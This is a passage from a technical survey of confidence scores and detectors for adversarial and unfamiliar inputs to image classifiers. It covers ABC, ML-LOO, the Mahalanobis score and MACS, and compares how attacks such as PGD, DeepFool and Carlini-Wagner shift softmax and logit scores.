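In an early abstract for *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Network*, Jha (2019) promised to evaluate the correlation between accuracy and confidence and to compare the results with the use of logits. The published abstract contains neither promise. The paper has no correlation coefficient, no AUROC and no curve for MSP or another logit-based score.

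The submitted version seems to have compared ABC with softmax confidence and with a Bayesian model, but neither comparison is in the published version. One reviewer quoted a caption's claim that softmax confidence was always high and didn't reflect accuracy, and asked whether this confidence was calibrated. The same reviewer couldn't tell from the plots whether ABC was better than the Bayesian model.

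All three reviewers were favourable, though two had substantial objections. The table lists the main objections and the authors' answers, taken from the documents NeurIPS published.

| Objection | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Calibrated probabilities are the natural competitor. | The authors added curves for Platt scaling. |
| There is no AUROC for finding misclassified inputs, or a test of how much accuracy improves when the classifier declines to answer. | They supplied a curve of accuracy after abstention in the response. |
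| A black baseline hides black pixels. | They tested DeepSHAP and plain gradients as alternatives. |
| Integrated Gradients maps of ImageNet photographs don't look sparse, so they may not narrow the search much. | They plotted the attributions, which were concentrated in a few features. |
| An attacker who knows about the attributions could produce adversarial inputs with high confidence. | They promised more tests on out-of-distribution data, to shift the focus away from attacks. |

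Platt scaling fits a small model on held-out labelled data to turn logits into probabilities, and temperature scaling is its simplest form. The published paper compares ABC with Platt scaling on one dataset, MNIST digits rotated by 50 degrees, by plotting the distributions of their scores. These plots can't show which method is better, because lower scores on rotated digits are an improvement only if they match the accuracy there or fall mainly on the wrong answers. A score that was always 0 would be the lowest possible but wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The reviewer who asked for the comparison noted that Platt scaling also seemed to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and didn't find it clear that ABC did better.

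The same reviewer questioned how often ABC's main advantage matters, since developers usually keep a validation set to decide when to stop training and which settings to use, and so already have what Platt scaling needs. This objection is strong for a developer but weaker for an operator who buys a finished network. Even then, the developer could calculate a temperature before delivery and pass on that single number without sharing any data. That temperature would fit the developer's data better than the operator's, a limitation that ABC was meant to avoid.

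Another reviewer had proposed a controlled demonstration: train a simple classifier with adjustable calibration, calibrate it by a standard method, and check whether ABC gave similar results. The Platt curves in the response compare two scores on images for which neither score is known to be right, so they don't provide this demonstration.

The abstention curve, which appears in the response to the reviewers, would have been the most informative addition to the published paper. It plots accuracy on rotated digits with backgrounds for the answers that remain after abstention. Like a risk-coverage curve, it depends on whether wrong answers score lower than right ones.

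In the meta-review explaining its decision to accept the paper, NeurIPS praised the ideas as novel and asked for a simple comparison with Platt scaling, a clarification of how sparse the attributions are, and a more detailed error analysis. The final version addresses sparsity with a plot showing that attributions on ImageNet are concentrated in the top few percent of features.

The objection about an informed attacker remained open. Jha and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that attributions are sensitive to small changes in the input. They argue that fooling a network and its confidence score together is harder than fooling the network alone, but they didn't test how much harder. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) name the possibility of such attacks as a main limitation of detectors that compare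 an image with altered copies of itself. They add that these detectors work only on images. ABC's algorithm needs only features and a baseline, so it isn't restricted to images, but its published tests all use them. In 2026, Kalita and Singh tested a related consistency score and reported the AUROCs that ABC's reviewers had asked for.

### ML-LOO

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced another detector based on attributions. It measures how widely the attributions vary across an image, rather than whether the label stays the same.

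The name refers to leave-one-out attributions. To find the contribution of pixel i, the detector sets that pixel to a reference value such as 0 and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls:

φᵢ(x) = f_c(x) − f_c(x with pixel i set to 0)

The basic version then computes the interquartile range of the attributions, which is the difference between their 75th and 25th percentiles, and flags the input if this range is large. Yang and colleagues found that attributions were more widely spread for attacked images than for ordinary ones. They suggest that attacks push images into unstable regions near a boundary between labels.

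ML-LOO relies on a different pattern from ABC. Suppose four pixels out of 1,000 decide the label and the other 996 have no effect. ABC would rate this image as fragile, but ML-LOO's basic score, the interquartile range of the pixel attributions, would be 0 because it ignores the top and bottom quarters. That score rises only when many ordinary pixels begin to have an effect.

Low confidence may account for part of that rise. In a network with two classes, a change of 0.1 in the margin moves a probability of 0.50 by 2.5 percentage points, but moves 0.99 by only about 0.1 points. An image near a boundary therefore has larger leave-one-out attributions even if its pixels affect the logits no more than usual. This would explain why, as Yang and colleagues report, the basic score also fails on attacks that continue until the network is confident in the wrong label.

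To solve this, they also measure the spread for neurons in the middle layers, where they found signs of uncertainty even when the final output was confident. The "ML" in the method's name stands for "multi-layer". A logistic regression combines the measurements into one score, so this version, unlike ABC, needs training examples. For each attack, the researchers trained the detector on 1,000 attacked images and their originals, then tested it on another 1,000 pairs.

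The table gives results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, alongside those of two detectors trained on the same examples. One detector uses the Mahalanobis score, and the other uses local intrinsic dimension (LID), which uses distances between features to estimate how many directions the data vary in around an input. The figures in brackets are the shares of attacked images the detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images.

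| Attack | ML-LOO | LID | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.997 (82%) | 0.972 (29%) | 0.770 (4%) |
| PGD | 0.999 (96%) | 0.970 (52%) | 0.958 (41%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 (86%) | 0.990 (55%) | 0.962 (57%) |
| DeepFool | 0.994 (89%) | 0.990 (57%) | 0.981 (60%) |

These results are much more informative than ABC's curves because they cover both overall ranking and detection at a strict threshold. Detection at a strict threshold can be poor even when AUROC is high. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.958 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it caught only 7% of the attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1% of inputs were attacked, about 7% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 46% for the CIFAR-10 network in the table.

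Whether ML-LOO outperforms ABC is unknown, because neither group tested the other's detector. The two also need different amounts of computation. Leave-one-out attributions take one pass through the network for every pixel, or 1,024 passes for a 32-by-32 CIFAR image and 50,176 for the 224-by-224 photographs common in ImageNet tests. Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ABC needs at most a few hundred gradient calculations for its attributions, plus one pass for every altered copy.

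## Distance in feature space: the Mahalanobis score

A network can label an image confidently even when the image's internal features are unlike those of any training image. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Mahalanobis score, which measures that difference directly as a distance from the training data in feature space. Earlier researchers had mostly tested their detectors on either unfamiliar images or adversarial attacks. The Mahalanobis score was the first prominent method proposed for detecting both.

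### Class averages and a shared covariance

The idea comes from linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical classifier that assumes the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the class average, with the same shape and orientation for every class. Under this assumption, the probability of each class is a softmax of linear functions of the features, which is also what the last layer of a network computes. Lee and colleagues infer that a trained network's features might follow such distributions too. This motivates the score but doesn't show that the features are Gaussian, because other distributions also lead to a softmax.

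They compute the score at one layer as follows:

1. Pass the training images through the network and record the features f(x) of each.
2. Average the features of each class c to get μ_c.
3. Subtract from each image's features its class average, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class average: d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).
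5. Report M(x), which is minus the smallest of these distances, so that a high score means the input is close to some class.

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose there are two features, and class A has its average at (0, 0) and class B at (10, 0). Within each class, the features vary independently, with a variance of 9 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Two new inputs, P and Q, are closest to class A.

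| Input | Euclidean distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A | Softmax probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P = (4, 0) | 4 | 4² / 9 = 1.8 | 0.75 |
| Q = (0, 2) | 2 | 2² / 0.25 = 16 | 0.996 |

P is the more unusual input by Euclidean distance, but Q is far more unusual by Mahalanobis distance. P's deviation of 4 in the first feature is only 1.3 standard deviations, while Q's deviation of 2 in the second feature is 4 standard deviations. The softmax probability does not reflect how unusual Q is. If the two classes are equally common, the softmax gives Q the same probability as an input exactly at A's average, because the second feature does not help separate A from B.

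To check the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues used the distance as a classifier, giving each image the label of the nearest class average. A 34-layer ResNet classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly this way, compared with 93.6% using its softmax. An 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet was less accurate with the distance (63.3%) than with its softmax (68.7%).

### Two refinements

The first refinement alters the input slightly before scoring it:

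x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

This is an FGSM step that raises the confidence score instead of the loss. The second refinement computes a score M_ℓ at the end of each block of layers ℓ and adds the scores up with weights α_ℓ:

final score = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x̂)

A logistic regression fits the weights to examples of good and bad inputs, so this version needs examples of the inputs it is supposed to detect.

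Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each refinement on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images. They compared the Mahalanobis score with MSP and with ODIN, which divides the logits by a high temperature and slightly changes the image to raise its softmax confidence.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
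| Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| with input adjustment | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| with all blocks | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| with both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The plain distance beat MSP but not ODIN. Most of the improvement came from the refinements, which Lee and colleagues had tuned on SVHN images.

### Tuning on the wrong unfamiliar images

In their main OOD tests, Lee and colleagues tuned the method on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset they then used for testing. An operator rarely has such unfamiliar images, so they repeated the tests with FGSM images in their place for tuning. Kamoi and Kobayashi later reran both versions, using code based on the original, in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020). The table gives AUROCs for ResNets. LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

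| Familiar and unfamiliar data | MSP | Tuned on the unfamiliar data | Tuned on FGSM | Tuned on FGSM, 2020 rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 0.910 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.844 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 0.758 | 0.982 | 0.823 | 0.654 |

The rerun closely reproduced the results for detectors tuned on the unfamiliar data, but not for those tuned on FGSM examples. Two of the four rerun values for the FGSM-tuned detectors are below MSP's, and one is well above the original. The layer weights seem unstable when the tuning examples differ from the inputs the detector will receive.

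Kamoi and Kobayashi also tuned the CIFAR-100 detector on one unfamiliar dataset and tested it on another. When tuned on SVHN, the detector had an AUROC of 0.434 on LSUN, so it ranked scene photographs as slightly more familiar than real CIFAR-100 images. When tuned on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 0.984 on the same photographs. Researchers had shrunk the photographs in both TinyImageNet and LSUN to 32 by 32 pixels, and the detector may have partly learned to recognise this resizing.

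Tuning can carry over between new classes within one dataset. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) tuned the detector on half of the unfamiliar classes and tested it on the other half, with some random noise images added. It still outperformed detectors that had seen no unfamiliar images, including their own. They caution that an operator is unlikely to have enough outliers, or varied enough ones, to do the same. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also warns that learned layer weights may not generalise beyond the examples used to choose them.

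### Known and unseen attacks

Lee and colleagues generated adversarial inputs with FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does. They fitted the logistic regression on 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the rest. The adversarial examples used for fitting came either from the attack being tested or, in a second setting, from FGSM alone. The table gives AUROCs for ResNets, with the local intrinsic dimension (LID) detector for comparison.

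| Data and attack | LID, attack known | Mahalanobis, attack known | LID, FGSM only | Mahalanobis, FGSM only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |
| SVHN, BIM | 0.907 | 0.972 | 0.849 | 0.954 |
| SVHN, DeepFool | 0.924 | 0.957 | 0.673 | 0.722 |
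| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.766 | 0.867 |

The detector trained on FGSM detected that attack nearly perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on every dataset. It also worked well on BIM, a closely related attack, and fairly well on Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool was much harder to detect without training on DeepFool examples. The 2020 rerun produced values close to the originals for these comparisons, so these results are more stable than those for unfamiliar images.

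The comparison also included a detector that combines MSP with the density of training features around the input. On SVHN it detected unseen DeepFool images better than the Mahalanobis score did (AUROC 0.843 against 0.722). But on CIFAR-10, after training on FGSM alone, its AUROC for BIM was 0.162. Kamoi and Kobayashi found a similar failure when they added ODIN to a version of the Mahalanobis score. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for unseen BIM images fell from 0.981 to 0.090. They attribute such failures to using softmax confidence, which attacks manipulate directly. A regression trained on one attack can learn a relationship between confidence and adversarial inputs that is reversed for another attack.

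The strength of the attacks matters too. On CIFAR-10, the average L∞ change from FGSM was about three times that from Carlini-Wagner, yet the ResNet still labelled 24% of the FGSM images correctly. Detection may have been near-perfect partly because FGSM distorted the images so visibly. In Yang and colleagues' comparison with ML-LOO, the same detector did much worse on FGSM images. In Raghuram and colleagues' tests, which included PGD with a budget of 1/255, the detector did well in some cases and failed in others, even when trained on attacked images. Kalita and Singh found in 2026 that the detector still ranked most clean images above PGD images where MSP ranked them the other way round.

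All these attacks are non-adaptive. Lee and colleagues ran one test that used knowledge of the detector, generating images by minimising their distance to a chosen class average. The images looked like random noise and received the chosen label, but the detector still distinguished them from CIFAR-10 photographs better than its rivals did. The test doesn't cover the more common kind of attack, which starts from a real photograph and changes it only slightly.

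### Why the score works

Kamoi and Kobayashi wanted to know why the score does well, because they doubted its assumption that all classes share one covariance. The logits depend largely on angles, so the classes tend to spread outwards from the centre in different directions, like spokes, and can't all have the same orientation.

They split the features into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. The squared distance is then a simple sum:

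d(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Here yᵢ is the input's deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the normal variance along it. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 512 features, the first nine directions explained about 70% of the variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested how much the first nine and the remaining 503 each contributed to classification and to detecting SVHN images.

| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC on SVHN |
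| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The directions that are nearly useless for classification account for all of the score's detection performance. Unfamiliar and attacked images deviate more along these directions than familiar images do, and dividing by a small λᵢ magnifies the deviation. Input Q above is an example.

If so, the score should work without class information. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the class averages with a single average over all training images and again got an AUROC of 0.939. This "marginal" version was competitive in most of their other tests, although its AUROC for DeepFool on a CIFAR-100 ResNet was 0.735, down from 0.853 with the original score. The original score therefore measures something largely separate from confidence in the label. That also explains why adding ODIN, which depends on that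 confidence, often improved the detection of unfamiliar images. On LSUN, for a CIFAR-10 detector tuned on SVHN, adding ODIN raised the marginal version's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.969.

The input adjustment shifted the features of SVHN images more than those of CIFAR-10 images. Small steps moved the SVHN images closer to the class averages, but a larger step overshot and left them further away than they had started, while the CIFAR-10 images were still closer than they had started. Separation improved only because of this overshoot, and the adjustment didn't help on some other networks and datasets.

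The explanation depends on the network. For a network trained to compare handwritten characters by distance, Euclidean distance gave a higher AUROC than the marginal score (0.847 against 0.803). *Beyond the Class Subspace* proves that if training squeezes both familiar and unfamiliar images into the few directions that separate the classes, the other directions hold almost no signal. The small constant that users often add to the covariance to keep its inverse stable also limits how much the score can magnify the remaining signal. Li and colleagues showed with their oracle test that the useful directions also vary with the unfamiliar data.

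### Later versions

Researchers now mostly use only the features just before the logits, according to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025). The score then has no layer weights, so it doesn't need examples of bad inputs, but it is often weak. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had AUROCs of 0.55 on near-OOD and 0.74 on far-OOD images with the Mahalanobis score, compared with 0.76 and 0.85 with MSP.

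Müller and Hein attribute much of the variation in the score's performance between networks to the lengths of the feature vectors. In networks where the score does badly, these lengths vary far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. Long vectors then get large distances and short vectors get small ones, whether or not the image is familiar. This explains why a plain black image, which barely activates the network, can be mistaken for a familiar one. They rescale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the averages and covariance, and report consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet models.

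*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) finds that the score works well on far-OOD images but often fails on near-OOD ones. It proposes a relative score, which takes the distance to a class and subtracts Kamoi and Kobayashi's marginal distance, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. This largely cancels the contribution of directions that don't separate the classes. In the two-feature example, with equal numbers of each class, Q's distance to A is 16 and its marginal distance is 16.7. The difference of −0.7 is the same as for an input exactly at A's average, so the relative score would miss Q.

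### What the score requires

Unlike a logit-based score, the Mahalanobis score needs labelled training images, or at least the averages and covariance computed from them. A supplier could provide these statistics without the images. For the last layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, these are about 267,000 numbers. The marginal version doesn't need the labels, but it still needs the images or their statistics.

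The operator must also be able to read the network's internal features, which rules out a service that returns only labels or probabilities. The input adjustment requires gradients too, and the full version needs a separate adjusted image for each layer. To choose its layer weights, the full version also needs examples of the inputs it is meant to detect, or substitutes such as images generated with FGSM.

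## How standard attacks move logit-based scores

Logit-based scores require less than the Mahalanobis score, but they are computed from the logits, which attackers set out to change. Attacks that stop once the label changes tend to leave an image with an unusually low confidence score, while attacks that continue tend to give it a higher score than almost any ordinary image.

### Where each attack stops

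*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) divides attacks into minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) makes a similar distinction but calls attacks that use their whole budget "maximum-confidence" attacks.

If a two-class linear classifier labels an image correctly with a logit margin of 3, its MSP is 0.95. DeepFool calculates the shortest step to the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply this step by 1.02 to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The margin then moves by 3.06, so the wrong label leads by 0.06 and the MSP falls to 0.51.

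The Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 ends in almost the same place. The loss term that favours a wrong label stops falling once that label's logit equals the highest of the others, so the optimiser can then reduce the loss only by making the change smaller. The changes are so small that rounding pixel values to whole numbers can weaken the attack. If necessary, Carlini and Wagner search the nearby valid images for one that works.

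FGSM has no such stopping point, so the attacker chooses only the budget, which determines the confidence. If a budget of 8/255 shifts the margin by 4.7, as in the earlier linear example, the wrong label leads by 1.7 and MSP is 0.85. Doubling the budget raises the lead to 6.4 and MSP to 0.998. Halving the original budget makes the attack fail, with the right label still ahead by 0.6.

In a real network, the direction that raises the loss near the original image may work poorly further away. FGSM takes its whole step in that direction, so its results vary. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found an average confidence of 79.3% in a shallow network and 97.6% in a deeper one. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports that average confidence in wrong answers rose and then fell as the budget grew, for a large family of CIFAR-10 networks.

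PGD recalculates the direction after every small step and keeps going after the label has changed. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability:

J = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The slope of the loss J is p_y − 1 with respect to the true class's logit and pₖ with respect to the logit of any wrong class k. Raising the loss therefore tends to lower the true class's logit and raise each wrong class's logit in proportion to its current probability. If the true class's probability has fallen to 0.10 and two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, the leading wrong class's logit is pushed up eight times as strongly as the other's, which widens its lead.

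This is only a tendency, because the attacker changes pixels and can't set each logit separately. The loss can also be high without high confidence. In a network with ten classes, the loss is 6.9 when the true class has a probability of 0.001, whether one wrong class has the remaining 0.999 or nine wrong classes have 0.111 each.

### The Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter

The Carlini-Wagner attack can also produce confident mistakes if the attacker raises κ, the margin by which the wrong label's logit should exceed the others. The table uses invented logits for a cat photograph that an attacker wants the network to label "dog". It assumes that the attack raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit by equal amounts, and that the size of the change grows in proportion.

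| Image | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | MSP | Size of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (6, 2, −2) | 0.98 | none |
| Attacked, κ = 0 | (4, 4, −2) | 0.50 | 1 |
| Attacked, κ = 2 | (3, 5, −2) | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Attacked, κ = 5 | (1.5, 6.5, −2) | 0.993 | 2.25 |
| Attacked, κ = 10 | (−1, 9, −2) | 0.9999 | 3.5 |

A detector that rejects images with an MSP below 0.90 catches the attack at κ = 0 and κ = 2. At κ = 5 it accepts the attacked image, which has a higher confidence than the original photograph. The attack at κ = 5 requires a change 2.25 times as large as at κ = 0.

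That increase in size may be acceptable, because the original changes are very small. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner report an average L2 change of 0.32 for their untargeted attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. Multiplying the Carlini-Wagner average by 2.25 gives 0.72, which is still smaller than DeepFool's average.

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) measured how κ affected a network's confidence in its wrong answers on CIFAR-10. Confidence was low at κ = 0 and generally rose with κ, though unevenly. Average confidence was highest at a κ of about 1,000, but confidence could already reach almost 100% at a κ of about 10 if the attack was strong enough in other respects.

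The κ setting also matters in detector tests. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a version of the attack aimed at a detector that measures the density of training features. At κ = 0, this version evaded that detector but not a confidence score.

A given κ also means different things in different networks, because it is measured in logits, whose scale varies. Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's logits much larger. The logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. A lead of 10 gives an MSP above 0.999 in either network, but it is a large margin for the ordinary network and probably a very small one for the distilled network. A detector that used the logit margin might therefore still reject the image in the distilled network.

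### Logits after the softmax has reached 1

Once MSP is close to 1, it cannot show how far an attack has gone. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) argue that MSP is therefore a poor measure of an adversarial example's strength. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) illustrates this with 1,000 attacked images on a ResNet-50. Under both Carlini-Wagner and iterated FGSM, the highest logit kept rising with further steps after the softmax output had levelled off.

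The paper calls such images over-optimised and proposes identifying them by their logits. This reverses the usual rule for confidence scores, since a detector would reject an image because its confidence score is too high. This can work with the maximum logit, which has no upper limit, but hardly with MSP, because many ordinary images also score almost 1.

However, attacked images don't always have high logits. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) found that on MNIST, correctly classified digits had higher average logits than attacked ones. One suggested explanation is that an attacker may find it easier to lower the other classes' logits than to raise the target's. In the cat example, logits of (−8, 2, −12) would give "dog" an MSP above 0.9999, but the maximum logit would be only 2, compared with 6 for the original photograph.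 MSP would accept this image, but a detector that rejects images with a low maximum logit could reject it.

### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors against FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the patch-like masked PGD. The perturbation budget for FGSM and PGD was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Their formula for masked PGD includes a budget, but they set none in the experiments. The attack therefore left a visible altered region of 8 by 8 pixels on the CIFAR images and 60 by 60 on ImageNet.

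The table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors, including the relative version of the Mahalanobis score.

| Data and score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, MSP | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, maximum logit | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet, energy | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet, Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
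| ImageNet, relative Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The ImageNet classifier was a ResNet-50 and the CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-18. On ImageNet, an image attacked with PGD had a higher MSP than an ordinary image in about 96% of pairs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, MSP accepted all the PGD images. Twelve of the 16 detectors, including MSP, had AUROCs below 0.06 for PGD on ImageNet.

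Energy and the maximum logit did even worse than MSP because PGD had raised the highest logit above that of nearly every ordinary photograph. MSP can't exceed 1, so it reflects only part of this increase, whereas the maximum logit and the energy reflect all of it, which counts as higher confidence in the detector.

An upper limit on the maximum logit would have caught most of these PGD images. The maximum logit's AUROC was 0.0012, so on average 0.12% of ordinary images had a higher maximum logit than a given PGD image. At most 12% of PGD images can therefore have 1% or more of the ordinary images above them, so a limit that rejects the top 1% of ordinary images would catch at least 88% of PGD images. It would not catch DeepFool images, and an attacker could stay below it by stopping PGD earlier.

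PGD did much less to reverse the ranking on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that a classifier with 95% accuracy already gives most ordinary images a confidence close to 1, which leaves attacked images little room to score higher. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. The budget, image size and type of network were the same, but accuracy was only 77%, and MSP's AUROC for PGD was 0.27.

DeepFool stops at the decision boundary, so the network has low confidence in the attacked images. Detection on ImageNet is still poor because the network is also unsure about many ordinary photographs, some of which show several objects.

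FGSM and masked PGD succeeded less often than the other attacks, particularly on CIFAR-10, where they succeeded on 59% and 68% of images. PGD and DeepFool succeeded on nearly all images in every test. Counting failed attempts as attacked images makes a detector look worse, because those images may keep their correct label and a high confidence.

The Mahalanobis score detected PGD almost perfectly on ImageNet and masked PGD fairly well, but it was close to guessing for FGSM and DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that it resists some attacks because it accounts for feature covariance. A simpler explanation may be that very large logits usually come from long feature vectors, which Müller and Hein showed tend to get large Mahalanobis distances. If so, the same change raises both the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance, but only the larger distance counts as a sign of an abnormal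 input. DeepFool moves the features just far enough to change the label, which leaves little for either score to detect.

Lorenz and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to each prediction, and found that DeepFool changed these maps very little for many images. They advise against relying on FGSM to test detectors, since it takes only one step and is weaker than PGD. In their results, MSP had an AUROC of 0.70 against FGSM on ImageNet, and a test with FGSM alone would not have shown that PGD reverses the ranking.

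### A score that compares many layers

Capelli and colleagues found a similar split on CIFAR-100 in December 2025. They tested MSP against Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, PGD and the closely related BIM. The classifiers were VGG16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The table gives AUROCs for MSP and for a new score, multi-layer analysis for confidence scoring (MACS).

| Inputs to detect | VGG16, MSP | VGG16, MACS | ViT-B/16, MSP | ViT-B/16, MACS |
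| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| BIM | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| PGD | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary errors | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

MSP was excellent against the attacks that stop near the boundary and about as good as guessing against the two that continue past it. Capelli and colleagues attribute the low confidence under Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool to the settings they chose. For ordinary errors, MSP tied for the highest AUROC on both networks with another score that uses the softmax output.

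MACS checks whether the network's earlier layers agree with its final label. It works as follows:

1. Compress the input of each selected layer into a short list of numbers, using the directions that matter most to that layer's weights.
2. Sort the compressed training data for each layer into clusters, and count how often each label occurs in each cluster.
3. For a new image, use the clusters it falls into to estimate the probability of every label at every layer. The result is a table with one column per layer.
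4. Compare this table with the typical table for the predicted label, which comes from training images that the network labelled correctly and with high confidence. The score is the cosine similarity of the two.

Suppose there are two layers and two labels, cat and dog. The typical table for "dog" has (cat, dog) probabilities of (0.2, 0.8) at the middle layer and (0, 1) at the last. An ordinary dog photograph with (0.3, 0.7) and (0, 1) scores 0.99. An attacked cat photograph with (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1) scores 0.79, because "cat" still has the higher probability at its middle layer. MSP could be the same for both photographs.

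The real version of MACS used 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 of ViT-B/16. MACS needs labelled training data and access to internal layers, but no examples of attacks. Computing it took about 2.8 times as long as classifying the image for VGG16 and about 0.95 times as long for ViT-B/16.

An operator doesn't know in advance which kind of bad input will arrive, so Capelli and colleagues set one threshold for each score and applied it to every kind. Each threshold accepted 95% of the ordinary images that the network labelled correctly. The table gives the share of bad inputs that passed.

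| Inputs | VGG16, MSP | VGG16, MACS | ViT-B/16, MSP | ViT-B/16, MACS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary errors | 65% | 63% | 57% | 55% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 57% | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 50% | 44% | 49% | 40% |
| Mildest corruption | 81% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| DeepFool | 19% | 36% | 30% | 23% |
| BIM | 82% | 77% | 69% | 51% |
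| PGD | 85% | 73% | 71% | 53% |

MACS accepted fewer bad inputs on average, but it was still a weak safeguard. It accepted about half the PGD images with ViT-B/16 and nearly three quarters with VGG16. With MSP, 30% of Carlini-Wagner images scored above the threshold, even though its AUROC against that attack was 0.96. The figures for mild corruption overstate the failures of both scores, because the test counts every corrupted image as bad, including any that the network still labels correctly.

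Attacked and ordinary images can have different confidence distributions even when the AUROC is 0.50, as happened with MSP on VGG16 under PGD. The threshold that passed 95% of ordinary images passed only 85% of PGD images. Some PGD images must therefore have had unusually low confidence, while enough others scored above typical ordinary images to bring the AUROC back to 0.50.

Training a detector on an attack did not always make it good at detecting that attack. Capelli and colleagues fitted the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector to examples of each attack they tested it on. On VGG16 it reached an AUROC of 0.94 for DeepFool and 0.92 for PGD, but only 0.65 for Carlini-Wagner, where plain MSP reached 0.96.

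### Confidence under adversarial patches

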